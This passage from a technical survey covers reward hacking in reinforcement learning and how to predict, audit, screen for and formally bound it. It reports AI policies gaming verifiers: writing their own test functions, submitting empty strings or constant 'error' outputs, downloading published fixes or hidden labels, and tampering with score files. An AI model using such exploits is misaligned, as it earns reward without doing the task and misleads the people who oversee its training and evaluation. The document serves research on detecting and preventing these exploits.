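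This was hard to predict from the category averages. Fine-tuning raised the judge's acceptance of empty symbols only from 24% to 30% and lowered its acceptance of gibberish from 21% to 11%. Lyu and colleagues also tested individual strings on both judges. The original judge accepted "{" on 13% of problems, and the fine-tuned judge accepted it on 63%. Training reinforces the exact strings that a policy writes, so an average over many variants can hide the one that the policy learns to exploit. These figures don't explain the gibberish, however.

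Lyu and colleagues also trained the same three starting policies against both judges on hard problems. All three exploited the fine-tuned judge, but only one exploited the original. Only that policy had a pattern whose exposure against the original judge exceeded 1.92 rewarded exploits per step, the lowest level at which any pattern took hold in the main runs.

### Exploits that come with correct answers

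The 14 patterns contain no real mathematics, so a policy that writes them gets no reward unless the judge makes a mistake. Other exploits can appear inside good answers, where ordinary learning may make them more common before the verifier's error has much effect.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using arithmetic problems and a checker that also accepted any answer containing a chosen phrase. For each phrase, they measured how often it appeared before training and whether answers containing it were correct more or less often than average. Common phrases usually spread either way. Among equally rare phrases, those that tended to appear in correct answers could spread, while those that tended to appear in wrong ones faded.

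Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a language-model judge that scored open-ended answers (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*). They added a bonus for one irrelevant feature at a time, such as self-praise or particular words. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, and it did so sooner when the feature had tended to accompany good answers during the first 60 steps. The researchers suspect that the other two features were too rare in those tasks for the policy to find within the run.

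Separately, exploits differ in how fast they grow after the policy finds them. A bonus for a strict output format grew slowest, and the model could produce that format only 66% of the time even when the prompt asked for it. It could produce each of the other features at least 95% of the time. Each run had only one planted bonus, so the experiment doesn't show which of several the policy would have picked up first. It does suggest measuring propensity again during training, since the starting value may soon be out of date.

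### How far the prediction extends

Lyu and colleagues tested one policy with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The 12 main runs in which a pattern took hold started from three fine-tuned policies, so they are not 12 independent tests. Including the two-pattern runs, there were nine starting policies. Exposure gave the correct prediction for all nine, propensity alone for four, and the false-positive rate alone for two.

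The artificial propensities are a more serious limitation. Without them, no pattern took hold within 300 steps, so the experiments show which exploit wins once several are common enough to compete, but not how exploits become that common in ordinary training. That could plausibly happen through fine-tuning data that contains some cheating, as in the experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, or through longer training.

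The method also cannot rank exploits that are missing from its list. Thirteen of the 14 patterns came from Huang and colleagues, who built their set after seeing a policy exploit a judge. A tester working from such a list might have missed the code strings that fooled the judge in *Gaia2*.

A sample of 4,000 can miss a rare pattern, even a listed one. Lyu and colleagues calculate with 95% confidence that a pattern absent from all 4,000 would produce at most 0.19 rewarded exploits per step. That is too few to matter in 300 steps. But they also found that onset came earlier in almost exact proportion to exposure, and extending their fitted line to 0.19 puts onset at roughly step 1,500, well within the length of the first DeepSeek-R1 run, which lasted 10,400 steps. The line may not hold that far outside the data. Onset also depends on the training recipe, which is why Deng and colleagues found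 that the initial rate of hacking alone does not reliably predict it.

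## Whether and when exploitation takes hold in training

Developers can use exposure to rank known exploits before training, but they also need to know whether any of these exploits will come to dominate the policy's behavior within the planned run, and how soon.

### Simulating a training run

Deng and colleagues built a simulator called SimHack to predict when exploitation takes hold. They trained two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, on LeetCode programming problems with a deliberate loophole in the reward. In 305 of their 325 runs, the prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution, but did not show the function. A solution earned full reward if it passed either the real tests or a run_tests() function that the model had written. In the other 20 runs, a solution could also earn full reward by passing only the examples in the problem statement.

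They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the answers exploit the loophole. Their count includes some correct solutions, because a model can solve the problem and still write a test function that accepts almost anything.

The exploit rate before training did not determine when onset occurred. One policy that exploited the loophole more often at the start took much longer to reach onset than another that rarely exploited it. For the same starting policy, the timing also changed with prompt order, learning rate and the number of answers per prompt. Even repeated runs of the same recipe reached onset at different steps.

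SimHack does not model the network's parameters. For each prompt, it tracks three probabilities: that the next answer is correct, that it exploits the loophole, and that it does neither. Each simulated step has three parts:

1. Take the prompts that the recipe schedules for this step, and draw answers at random from their current probabilities.
2. Score each answer against the other answers to the same prompt, as GRPO does.
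3. Use the scores to adjust the probabilities for every prompt, including those outside the batch.

Leaving out a smoothing term, the adjustment is

$$\Delta_{t+1} = (1+\eta_t A_t)\,\Delta_t + \eta_t b_t.$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is how far training has moved the log-odds of an exploit on one prompt, relative to an answer that does neither, and $\eta_t$ follows the learning rate. $A_t$ amplifies or dampens the change so far, and $b_t$ adds a further change, which can come from exploits on other prompts. Both terms depend on the sampled answers, and SimHack learns how from records of real runs.

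Suppose a policy exploits the loophole in 1% of its answers to a prompt. Increasing the exploit's log-odds by a $\Delta$ of 2, 4 or 5 raises that rate to 7%, 36% or 60%, respectively. If training increases the log-odds steadily, the exploit rate therefore changes little at first and then rises quickly.

### How accurate the simulator is

Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6B model with one recipe, then used it to predict the onset for the 4B model with eight recipes, all involving the run_tests() loophole. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. The rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85, where 1 would mean the predicted order was exactly right.

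For comparison, the median of five real runs of each recipe predicted the median of five others with an average error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67. SimHack did better partly because it averages out chance over 100 simulated runs per recipe, while a median of five runs is noisy. With enough real runs, their median would presumably predict better than SimHack. Both sets of runs used the same recipe, so the 23.5% error reflects how much the onset depends on luck.

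Both methods had an error of exactly zero on one of the eight recipes. That recipe used a lower learning rate, so its runs probably never reached onset, and the study records the last step as the onset for such runs. Without this recipe, the average errors are 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the real runs.

The ten small runs took about 133 GPU hours, compared with 49 for a single run of the larger model. SimHack also requires the starting probabilities for every prompt, which the researchers estimated by sampling 1,024 answers to each of 992 prompts, or about a million in total. That is roughly as many answers as 20 training runs of the larger model generate at the usual batch size, although sampling doesn't involve updating the model. A developer can reuse these samples for every recipe with the same starting policy, so the method makes most sense for comparing many recipes.

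Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose the order of the training prompts. They designed several orders by hand, picked four that did well in simulation, and trained on these and four standard ones (random, easiest first, most exploited first and most exploited last). On average, exploitation began 96.6% later with the chosen orders than with the standard ones, and the rate of honest, correct answers before then was 4.7% higher in relative terms. Because they did not train on the other hand-designed orders, it is unclear how much of the gain came from selecting orders by simulation and how much from the designs themselves.

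The common practice of starting with the easiest prompts led to exploitation earlier than many of the alternatives did. This may be because it groups the hard prompts at the end, where few honest answers succeed and training has little to reinforce other than an exploit.

SimHack needs a detector that recognises the exploit, so it cannot discover exploits itself. It also needs training runs of a smaller model in the same environment. Delaying exploitation helps only if the developer stops training or fixes the reward before the exploit takes over.

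### Predicting whether an exploit will persist

In their audit experiments, Li and colleagues also tried to predict whether a given audit plan would suppress an exploit that policies already used in about a quarter of their answers.

To predict the outcome, they sampled the starting policy on about 1,000 prompts and added up the advantages that exploits would receive under the plan. They predicted that the exploit would persist if the total was positive and fade if it was negative.

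Suppose 4 of 16 answers to a prompt are exploits and the other 12 fail. Each exploit has an advantage of about +1.7, which becomes −1.7 if an audit catches all four and the penalty reverses the sign. If every prompt were like this, auditing a third of them would leave an average advantage of about +0.6 per exploit, and auditing two thirds would leave about −0.6. In practice, fewer audits can be enough if they target the prompts where exploits have the largest advantages.

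The prediction was right in 33 of 39 runs. Li and colleagues counted an exploit as suppressed if it made up less than 2% of answers in the last ten of 40 steps, and as persistent if it made up at least 10%. They recorded 16 of the predictions before training, and 13 of these were right. For example, they predicted that auditing 20% of accepted answers would suppress the exploit but auditing 10% would not. By the end of training, the exploit made up 40% to 45% of answers in the two runs with 10% auditing and less than 0.3% in the two with 20%.

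The three recorded predictions that missed ended between the two thresholds, at 2.2%, 3.4% and 7.9%. In the 7.9% run, which combined few audits with a very heavy penalty, the exploit faded for about 15 steps and then returned. When the researchers continued this run, the method predicted a rate below 10%, but the rate rose to 40.5%. The other three misses also involved a very heavy penalty. In each, the total was negative but close to zero, and the exploit persisted.

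The size of the total was a poor guide to which plan would work best. One auditing rule made the total more negative than the standard plan did, yet the exploit ended up in 47.8% of answers, compared with 31.3% under the standard plan. Adding up advantages ignores how the updates from different answers interact. Li and colleagues also didn't compare their method with a simple baseline, so it is hard to judge how good a result 33 out of 39 is. Every run started after the exploit had become common, so the results are of little help in predicting when a new one will appear.

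Developers can also look for warning signs during training. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a coding model on tests with three known flaws. At regular checkpoints, they showed it a fixed set of solutions that exploited the tests and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and how it got past them. They scored the model by the share of solutions for which it gave strong answers to all three questions.

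This score passed 0.35 about 40 steps before exploits reached a sustained 25% of the model's own answers. At checkpoints where the model was still exploiting the tests in fewer than 5% of its answers, a high score was followed 20 steps later by an average exploit rate of 37%, compared with 5% after a low score. Beigi and colleagues call the 0.35 threshold descriptive, so the 40-step lead would need testing on new runs before anyone relied on it as a warning.

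### Rewarded errors that did not spread

The exploits in these experiments worked on many different prompts. Zhang studied a more ordinary flaw, test suites that miss some bugs. MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and an extended version, MBPP+, has about 105. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 of the tasks for 400 GRPO steps. Five runs used the original tests as the reward, and five used the additional tests from MBPP+. Everything else was the same, and Zhang preregistered the main analyses.

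Before training, Zhang sampled 16 answers per task from the starting model. Among the answers that passed a task's original tests, the share that failed the additional tests was the task's leakiness. This audit takes little compute, and it predicted where the original tests would reward apparently wrong code during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80 across 216 tasks. On tasks the audit flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded answers failed the additional tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. The correlations were 0.81 and 0.70 for two other small models.

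Mistakes in the additional tests may partly explain the correlation, since Zhang used the same tests for the audit and to measure errors during training. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded answers that failed the additional tests and confirmed only 47.6% as wrong. The other failures had causes such as faulty tests, invalid inputs and time limits.

Although exploiting the flaw was rewarded from the start, the policy did not exploit it much more as training went on. Answers that failed the additional tests made up 14.5% of rewarded answers in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. On 292 new tasks, the policies trained on the original tests ended 0.20 percentage points behind the others. The 95% upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance.

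The two groups of policies did differ in the reward they earned, which was 8.37 points higher with the original tests.

### How a flaw can pay without being learned

The main reason is probably that GRPO gives wrong code that passes the tests the same reward, and therefore the same advantage, as correct code. Suppose 30% of the answers to a task are correct, 10% contain a bug that the tests miss, and 60% fail. Training might raise the first two shares, both by half, to 45% and 15%. Missed bugs would then be more common, but they would still affect a quarter of the answers that pass, as they did before training.

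A policy that writes its own run_tests() function passes far more reliably than one that honestly attempts a hard problem, so GRPO reinforces this exploit. The exploit also works on other problems, so learning it on one prompt raises the policy's reward on others. A buggy program, by contrast, passes only because of a gap in one task's tests. On the task with the largest persistent leak, the 55 errors Zhang confirmed were all different programs, with no common trick for the policy to learn.

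Some training steps favoured wrong code. In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted answer, every accepted answer failed the additional tests, so none of the positive advantage went to code that passed them. Even so, the share of such answers did not grow. Zhang also sampled the untrained models on 11 persistent errors and kept only the answers that passed the original tests and failed the additional ones. For nine of the errors, the same wrong output was at least as common in these samples as in the corresponding answers from training, which suggests that the tests were mostly selecting mistakes the models already made.

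An exploit with high exposure therefore takes over only if it also earns more reward than the honest answers it competes with. Nobody has tested this explanation by changing only the type of flaw, and the experiments with run_tests() also used different models and harder problems.

Zhang's result also comes from fairly weak training. The policies improved on the new tasks by only 1.6 to 2.9 points, so a loss of 0.75 points would be between a quarter and half of the gain. Zhang later ran two of the models for 800 steps and again found no growth, but for one of them the test had roughly a 63% chance of missing a four-point rise over the run.

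### Screening environments with an exploit-seeking agent

Production training uses far larger models and many kinds of task at once. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes two models. The larger has about a trillion parameters and cost $2.6 million to train with reinforcement learning. Most of the tasks involved programming, and many required the model to repair a bug in an open-source project.

In early experiments, the model often looked up the published fix instead of working out its own. When asked to repair an old version of pytest, a Python testing tool, it installed a newer version and read the corrected code. In other cases, it downloaded the project's latest source or read the discussion of the bug online. The resulting patches could pass the tests and so earn reward.

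Xiaomi removed leftover files that revealed solutions, deleted the project history after the task's starting point and restricted network access. It then told a separate agent to look for remaining exploits. The agent tried the known methods and searched for new ones, and it found many exploits that had not appeared in the earlier training experiments. Xiaomi fixed these and kept rerunning the agent, fixing the further weaknesses it found, until the agent could not exploit any of the environments.

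During the final training runs, the share of attempts with a confirmed exploit stayed below 2% for both models. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well the screening worked, because there was no comparison run without it. Xiaomi had also trained the model on examples in which it noticed and corrected its own cheating, and had told it not to look up solutions. During training, a grading agent cancelled the reward for any exploit it confirmed.

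Each step used about 25,000 attempts, so if the 2% figure covers all tasks, there could have been up to 500 confirmed exploits per step. The figure leaves out exploits that nobody recognised and may leave out behaviour that falls short of outright cheating. The grading agent cancelled rewards when it confirmed that a solution depended on a leaked or outside answer. In a separate comparison, policies trained without this grader increasingly suppressed error messages, relaxed validation and changed configuration settings to pass tests.

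Xiaomi expected the policy to find shortcuts that the screening had missed, and kept auditing the policy's attempts throughout training. It used the findings to tighten the environments further, but does not list the exploits it found during training.

### What a policy found after an audit

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) give a fuller account of exploits found during training. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of up to nine agents, using 147 environments for tasks such as programming, science and finance. They audited the environments before training, and then checked between 10,000 and 100,000 attempts every one to three days. They made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories over the run.

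Many of these fixes dealt with crashes, broken tasks or correct answers marked as wrong, rather than exploits. The table shows how many repositories needed at least one fix for each kind of exploitable flaw. Some repositories had more than one kind.

| Flaw | Example | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback reveals part of the answer | After a failed attempt, the environment lists the hidden tests by name | 60 |
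| A constant answer scores well | An interpreter that always prints "error" gets 75% of the best honest score | 16 |
| Another program does the work | A server supposedly written in Rust starts a Python server | 15 |
| The solution can be recovered | The fix is still in the project's history | 14 |
| The reward pays for the wrong thing | Reward rises with the number of tool calls | 11 |
| Stored answers replace a working program | A compiler contains a table of outputs for the public test programs | 2 |

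A small search before training could have found some of these exploits. Submitting "error" for every input to the interpreter task would have revealed the problem at once, yet 53 of 225 attempts in training ended with exactly the score that this answer gets. Zarov and colleagues now recommend checking that trivial answers, such as an empty output or one that always fails, score close to zero.

The compiler exploit would have been harder to anticipate. The designers had expected agents to store answers, so they graded each compiler on altered copies of the public test programs. But the alterations only renamed variables and changed spacing, and one agent built a table that ignored variable names and spacing. It matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best legitimate compiler scored 289. When the researchers also altered the code itself, for example by adding redundant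 parentheses, the table failed on 98.6% of the programs.

Blocking one exploit often led the policy to another, much as blocking the leading exploit had allowed a different one to become dominant in the experiments on language-model judges. In a set of programming tasks, the researchers removed the fixes from the project history, but agents downloaded them from GitHub in 24 of 66 attempts. Those attempts earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

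Zarov and colleagues conclude that "the policy is the most thorough auditor", because training attempts first revealed many kinds of flaw. However, they were comparing training with code review, and they do not describe running an exploit-seeking agent in the environments before training, as Xiaomi did. Xiaomi's agent found many exploits that earlier training had not revealed, so each method can catch flaws that the other misses. Neither team measured how much the two sets of exploits overlap.

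Zarov and colleagues also found a leak in the programming tasks that Xiaomi had released. In 519 of 2,698 tasks, or about 19%, an agent could read the finished code on the main branch of the project's repository. Xiaomi had reported removing later versions of the code from every task, and its screening was meant to catch such leaks. Xiaomi may have used different tasks for its own models, so the leak does not contradict the 2% figure. But either Xiaomi did not screen the released tasks, or its screening missed the finished code in almost a fifth of them.

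## What a search that finds nothing shows, compared with sound analysis

A tester who samples $n$ of a policy's answers and finds no exploit can still put an upper limit on how common exploits are. If each answer independently has probability $p$ of being an exploit, the chance of finding none is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. If exploits were more common than that, the sample would have had a better than 95% chance of containing one.

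Medical researchers call this the rule of three and apply it to side effects that no patient in a trial has had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the rule for samples larger than 30 and cautions that seeing no cases of a side effect does not mean the treatment never causes it.

After 1,500 answers without an exploit, the limit is 1 in 500. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, a sample of 1,500 would miss the exploit 86% of the time. But a training run of 300 steps with 256 answers each, like those in the exposure experiments, draws 76,800 answers. About eight of them would be exploits even if training didn't make exploits more common, and training could reinforce each one that the verifier accepts.

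To limit the expected number of exploits in a run to one, a tester would need three clean answers for every answer in the run, or 230,400 in this case. A more practical goal is to rule out exploits that are common enough to spread quickly. In one of the exposure experiments, a pattern that began at about 1.5 rewarded answers per step took hold within 50 steps. That rate is 0.6% of the answers, and about 500 clean answers are enough to rule it out. Longer training runs give rarer exploits time to spread, so they need larger samples.

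The limit applies only to the distribution the tester sampled, which comes from one policy, one set of prompts and one set of sampling settings. Training changes the policy, so the limit may soon be out of date. Random inputs can be an even worse guide to what a policy will learn. The robot described earlier can earn 120 points without reaching position 10, but this happens in fewer than one in ten million runs of random moves. A tester who tried 1,500 such runs would almost certainly miss this behaviour, while a learning policy could reach it by improving a little at a time.

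An average can also hide a problem in one kind of task. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which covers drug safety, notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups. If the 1,500 answers are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, each kind has only 150, and the limit for each is 2%.

The rule also assumes that the tester would recognise every exploit. If the oracle catches only half of them, the limit after 1,500 clean answers doubles to 1 in 250.

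### Why guided searches lose this limit

The rule of three requires independent draws from a fixed distribution. Simulated annealing and Bayesian optimization choose each input based on earlier results, which can help them find violations sooner. In *Part-X*, Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) point out that this dependence on earlier results also makes it hard to draw conclusions when a search finds nothing.

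Suppose an optimizer spends 1,450 of its 1,500 simulations around one local minimum. The tester learns a lot about that region but has only 50 simulations from the rest of the input space. Even if those 50 were independent random draws, the limit would be 6%, rather than the 0.2% that 1,500 such draws would give.

A tester can keep a valid limit by reserving part of the budget for random sampling. Of 1,500 simulations, for example, 500 could use inputs drawn at random and the optimizer could use the other 1,000. If none of those 500 violates the requirement, the limit is 0.6%.

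### Convergence in the long run

Some guided searches come with a proof that they eventually succeed. Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues (2011), in *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, analysed the annealing-style search in S-TaLiRo. Over a long enough run, it visits each input with a frequency proportional to

$$e^{-\beta\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the input's robustness and $\beta$ corresponds to $1/T$ in simulated annealing. With $\beta = 0.1$, an input with a robustness of −10 comes up about 20 times as often as one with a robustness of 20.

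The result assumes that the system always responds to the same input in the same way, and that a finite list of numbers describes each input signal. It also assumes a bounded input space with a finite number of points. Abbas and colleagues consider this last assumption harmless because computers store numbers with limited precision.

The search takes too long to approach these frequencies for the theorem to give a useful limit after 1,500 simulations. The time grows as a power of the number of possible inputs, and ten numbers with 100 possible values each already give $10^{20}$ inputs. Local minima slow the search further.

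Earlier convergence proofs for simulated annealing covered discrete spaces and continuous scores on closed and bounded spaces, but the robustness score can jump, for example when a car changes gear. *Convergence proofs for Simulated Annealing falsification of safety properties* (Abbas and Fainekos, 2012) derives conditions under which annealing still converges to the global minimum when the score is discontinuous or consists of several numbers. A user can't tell from convergence alone when to stop searching.

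Lecchini-Visintini, Lygeros and Maciejowski (2007), in *Simulated Annealing*, reformulated the method so that they could guarantee its performance after a finite time for any problem with continuous variables on a bounded domain. A guarantee this general cannot rule out every violation because, unless we assume more about the score, the score could fall below zero in a region too small for the search to hit.

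### Estimating how much of the input space is unsafe

Pedrielli and colleagues designed Part-X, one of the competition tools mentioned earlier, to give a useful answer even when it finds no violation. It treats the input space as a box and repeats these steps:

1. Simulate some inputs in each box and fit a Gaussian process to their robustness.
2. Label a box as safe if even a pessimistic estimate of its lowest robustness is positive, or as violating if even an optimistic estimate of its highest robustness is negative.
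3. Split the boxes that remain uncertain, and withdraw any label that new simulations call into question.

When its search ends, Part-X estimates the total volume of inputs that violate the requirement. Pedrielli and colleagues tested it on a simulated F-16 fighter whose autopilot must keep it above the ground for 15 seconds. The search varied the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw. For each starting altitude, they ran Part-X 50 times with up to 5,000 simulations per run, and compared the results with those of 250,000 uniformly random simulations, also divided into 50 runs.

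| Starting altitude (feet) | Part-X runs that found a crash | Random runs that found a crash | Lowest altitude Part-X found (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,338.0 | 35 | 15 | −0.45 |
| 2,338.2 | 23 | 6 | −0.25 |
| 2,338.4 | 4 | 0 | −0.04 |
| 2,338.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 2,350.0 | 0 | 0 | 11.62 |

At 2,338.4 feet, none of the 250,000 random simulations ended in a crash. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 83,000 inputs lead to a crash. But Part-X found crashes in four of its runs.

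At a starting altitude of 2,338.5 feet, neither method found a crash. Part-X still could not rule one out, and its upper limit on the volume of violating inputs was 1.3% of the volume it had estimated at 2,300 feet. Near the threshold, the lowest altitude (last column of the table) rises by about as much as the starting altitude does. Crashes therefore probably stop being possible at around 2,338.44 feet, which a count of passes and failures could not have shown.

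The guarantees for Part-X require the robustness to be bounded and smooth within each of a number of regions, though it may jump between them. They require a Gaussian process fitted to the first samples to pass cross-validation, which checks how well the model predicts points left out of the fit. The theory also assumes that the model's settings are known, but the tool has to estimate some of them from its simulations.

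The F-16 test had only three inputs, and Pedrielli and colleagues left problems with more inputs to later work. Part-X is also a poor fit for pass/fail verifiers, because their flat scores give the Gaussian process no trend to model.

### Bounding the reward from above

A search finds the reward that some run can earn, whereas sound analysis can prove an upper limit on the reward of every run. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan describe many verification procedures as best-effort searches for a proof, so these too can fail, leaving it unknown whether any run exceeds the limit.

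One common technique, reachability analysis, computes a set that contains every state the system can reach within a given time. It is highly automatic but can be imprecise for systems that are nonlinear or switch between modes. Another technique uses an invariant, a condition that holds at every moment of every run. A person usually has to come up with the invariant, and software can then check it.

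Reachability analysis can raise false alarms (Bogomolov, 2019). When used to bound a reward, it gives a valid upper limit, but perhaps no real run earns that much.

For the robot, the simplest analysis bounds each of the 40 steps separately. No step earns more than 5 points apart from the final bonus of 10, so the total is at most

$$40 \times 5 + 10 = 210.$$

This bound is sound but loose, because it allows for a robot that takes 40 forward steps on a track with only 11 positions. If a search has found a run worth 120 points, the true maximum lies between 120 and 210, which leaves the tester with 90 points of uncertainty.

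Either method can narrow the gap. More searching might find a run that shuttles back and forth and reaches position 10 on the last step, which raises the lower figure to 135. Analysis can lower the upper figure by using an invariant, namely that the robot's position equals its forward steps minus its backward steps. With $f$ forward and $b$ backward steps,

$$f + b \leq 40 \quad\text{and}\quad f - b \leq 10.$$

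Adding the two gives $2f \leq 50$, so the robot can take at most 25 forward steps and earn at most $25 \times 5 + 10 = 135$ points. The two figures are now equal, so 135 is the exact maximum.

For the audit formula, the most that a run can earn without arriving is more relevant. Such a run never gets past position 9, so $f - b \leq 9$ and $2f \leq 49$. Since $f$ is a whole number, it is at most 24, which gives 120 points. A search that had found a 120-point run without arrival could stop, because no other such run earns more.

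Analysis is most useful after a repair. With the 5-point penalty for backward steps suggested earlier, the total reward equals 5 times the robot's final position, plus 10 if it arrives. A run can therefore earn at most 60 points, or 45 if the robot doesn't arrive. These bounds don't depend on the step limit, so they hold for runs of any length.

A program could also have found the 135 without anyone noticing the inequalities. It could work backwards from step 40, calculating the most reward the robot can still earn from each position with each number of steps left. The results would fit in a table of only a few hundred entries. But if the state consisted of ten such positions instead of one, the table would need about 26 billion entries for every step. Analysts usually accept looser bounds to avoid this growth.

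### What each method needs and what it gives

| | Search | Sound analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a clean result | No exploit in the runs it tried; with random draws, also a limit on how common exploits are | No exploit in any run that the model covers |
| False alarms | Only if the oracle or simulator is wrong | Possible whenever the bounds are loose |
| What the tester must have | A reward function and simulator that run | Code or a mathematical model of both |
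| Effect of size | Runs on large systems but covers less of the input space | Bounds get looser or take much longer to compute |
| Output when there is a fault | A trajectory that anyone can replay | A bound above the threshold, which may not point to a real run |

Even a small model can be too complex for formal tools. The transmission model that Abbas and colleagues used in 2011 had 69 blocks, two continuous variables and a chart of gear-shifting rules. They considered it small, but the formal tools of the time could not handle its lookup tables and switching conditions. S-TaLiRo found a violation of a requirement on vehicle and engine speed in 41 simulations.

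A reward that includes a language-model judge is much harder to analyse in full, but a tester can sometimes bound the total without analysing the judge. Suppose an answer earns 10 points for passing the tests, plus twice the judge's score, which always lies between 0 and 1. An answer that fails the tests earns at most 2 points, even if the judge gives it the maximum score. Proving this requires analysing only the code that combines the scores and enforces the judge's range. The proof doesn't show that answers which pass the tests are correct.

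Neither method can fix a wrong statement of intent. The repaired reward still gives 60 points both to a robot that arrives on step 40 and to one that goes straight there. If the designer wanted the robot to arrive promptly, a proof that uses "eventually reaches position 10" is correct but addresses the wrong requirement.

### Attack first, then prove

Researchers who verify neural networks routinely combine search and proof. A typical task is to show that no small change to an image alters a classifier's answer. Many tools attack the network first, for example with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the image in the direction that favours a wrong answer and moves it back whenever it leaves the permitted range. A successful attack disproves the claim. If the attack fails, the tool calculates bounds on each layer's outputs from the bounds on its inputs. If the final bounds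 exclude every wrong answer, this proves the claim. If they don't, stronger tools split the problem and bound each part separately, as the interval analysis of $x(1-x)$ did earlier.

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results on the main track's 3,373 tasks. One entry, SuperSimple, is a deliberately basic tool that attacks the network and then computes bounds without splitting. Another, SobolBox, only searches.

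| Tool | Counterexamples | "No violation" answers | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN (first place) | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 |
| Vibecheck (second place) | 1,161 | 1,947 | none listed |
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 | 14 |
| SobolBox | 355 | 204 | 2 |

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. A simple attack is therefore enough for most of the faults that any tool can find, and the extra effort in the best tools goes mainly into proofs. Some of the difference has other causes. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, and the competition's statistics list 17 benchmarks for it and 24 for the winner. Even the winner left about 6% of the tasks unsolved.

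SobolBox samples the network, uses optimizers to search for its highest and lowest outputs, and answers "no violation" if the resulting range contains none. These answers are not proofs, and the tool's developer calls them "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers deducted 150 points for a wrong answer and gave 10 for a correct one, so answering raised the expected score only if the chance of being right was above about 94%. SobolBox's record suggests that, on suitable problems, a failed search can be good evidence that no violation exists. But the organisers usually learn that such an answer is wrong only when another tool finds a counterexample, so there may be more errors than they recorded.

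Sound tools also give wrong results, because proving a method sound doesn't guarantee that its implementation is free of bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples. Agate had 955, which its developer blames partly on a late bug in the code that processes counterexamples. One benchmark tests for such bugs with 100 artificial problems whose answers are known in advance.

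Counterexamples are easier to trust than proofs because the organisers can run the network on the submitted input. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require checkable proofs too. Until then, search can partly check an analysis. The tool ACT compares sampled runs with its calculated bounds, and any value outside those bounds reveals a bug. If an analysis of the robot had given a maximum of 130 points, the 135-point run would have exposed the error.

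Search can be worthwhile even after a correct proof. Abbas and colleagues recommend it for finding runs that meet the requirement by only a small margin, since these may point to a weak design.

The competition also shows that this approach is far from covering language-model judges. Its largest network has 138 million parameters, while one of the judges that accepted "Thought process:" as an answer has about 70 billion. Many of the tasks concern small changes to a single input, whereas a policy can write any answer. One benchmark does require a property to hold for every state of a control system, but its networks have only about 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs.

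However, verification tools may be getting easier to build. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, finished close behind the winner. Programming agents might also make it practical to write an analysis for a particular reward function.

### A formal check on agent evaluations

Many exploits by AI agents have little to do with how a verifier scores an answer. The agent instead reads hidden answers, changes the verifier's files or tampers with the recorded score. Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, analyse these routes formally. Their system is for benchmarks, but training environments for agents often have the same parts: a workspace, a verifier and a reward. It uses seven conditions:

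| Condition | Example of a breach |
|---|---|
| Protected information stays hidden from the agent | The agent downloads the answer key |
| The agent cannot change what the verifier relies on | The agent edits the checker's configuration |
| Only declared files reach the verifier | An extra file affects the tests |
| The score comes from the verifier | The system reads the score from a file the agent can write |
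| Failures do not count as passes | A crash leads to a full score |
| Nothing leaks between runs or through feedback | A log from an earlier run reveals hidden tests |
| Accepted work means what the benchmark intends | The verifier accepts copied answers as original work |

Zheng and colleagues wrote a small model of an evaluation, from setup to the release of results, and checked its possible states with a program called TLC. They confirmed that safe configurations never breach the first six conditions, that an honest run can still succeed, and that unsafe configurations produce counterexamples. Checking the model doesn't prove that a real evaluation system enforces the same rules. The seventh condition depends on meaning, so BenchShield records it as a question for review instead of enforcing it.

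Before an agent runs, BenchShield examines the task's files and settings and builds a graph of which components can read, change or pass on which resources. It uses the graph to trace where protected information, the agent's influence, failures and leftover data could travel. For example, if the agent can write to a file that the verifier later relies on, the analysis reports a possible exploit. The analysis is meant to include every such path, even if no agent would use it.

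Some facts become available only during a run, including the contents of files the agent creates, the websites it contacts, the work it submits and any crashes. The same task can also have honest and dishonest solutions. In one task, agents had to work out which customer records belonged together. One agent wrote a program to do this, while another downloaded the hidden labels and converted them into the required format. The verifier accepted both solutions, so only a record of what the agents did could distinguish them.

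BenchShield therefore also monitors each run and gives one of four verdicts. "Checked" means the run met the conditions that apply to it. "VectorExposed" means the task allows an exploit but there is no evidence that the agent used it. "AgentViolation" means the agent tried or used a forbidden route, and "Inconclusive" means the evidence is missing or contradictory.

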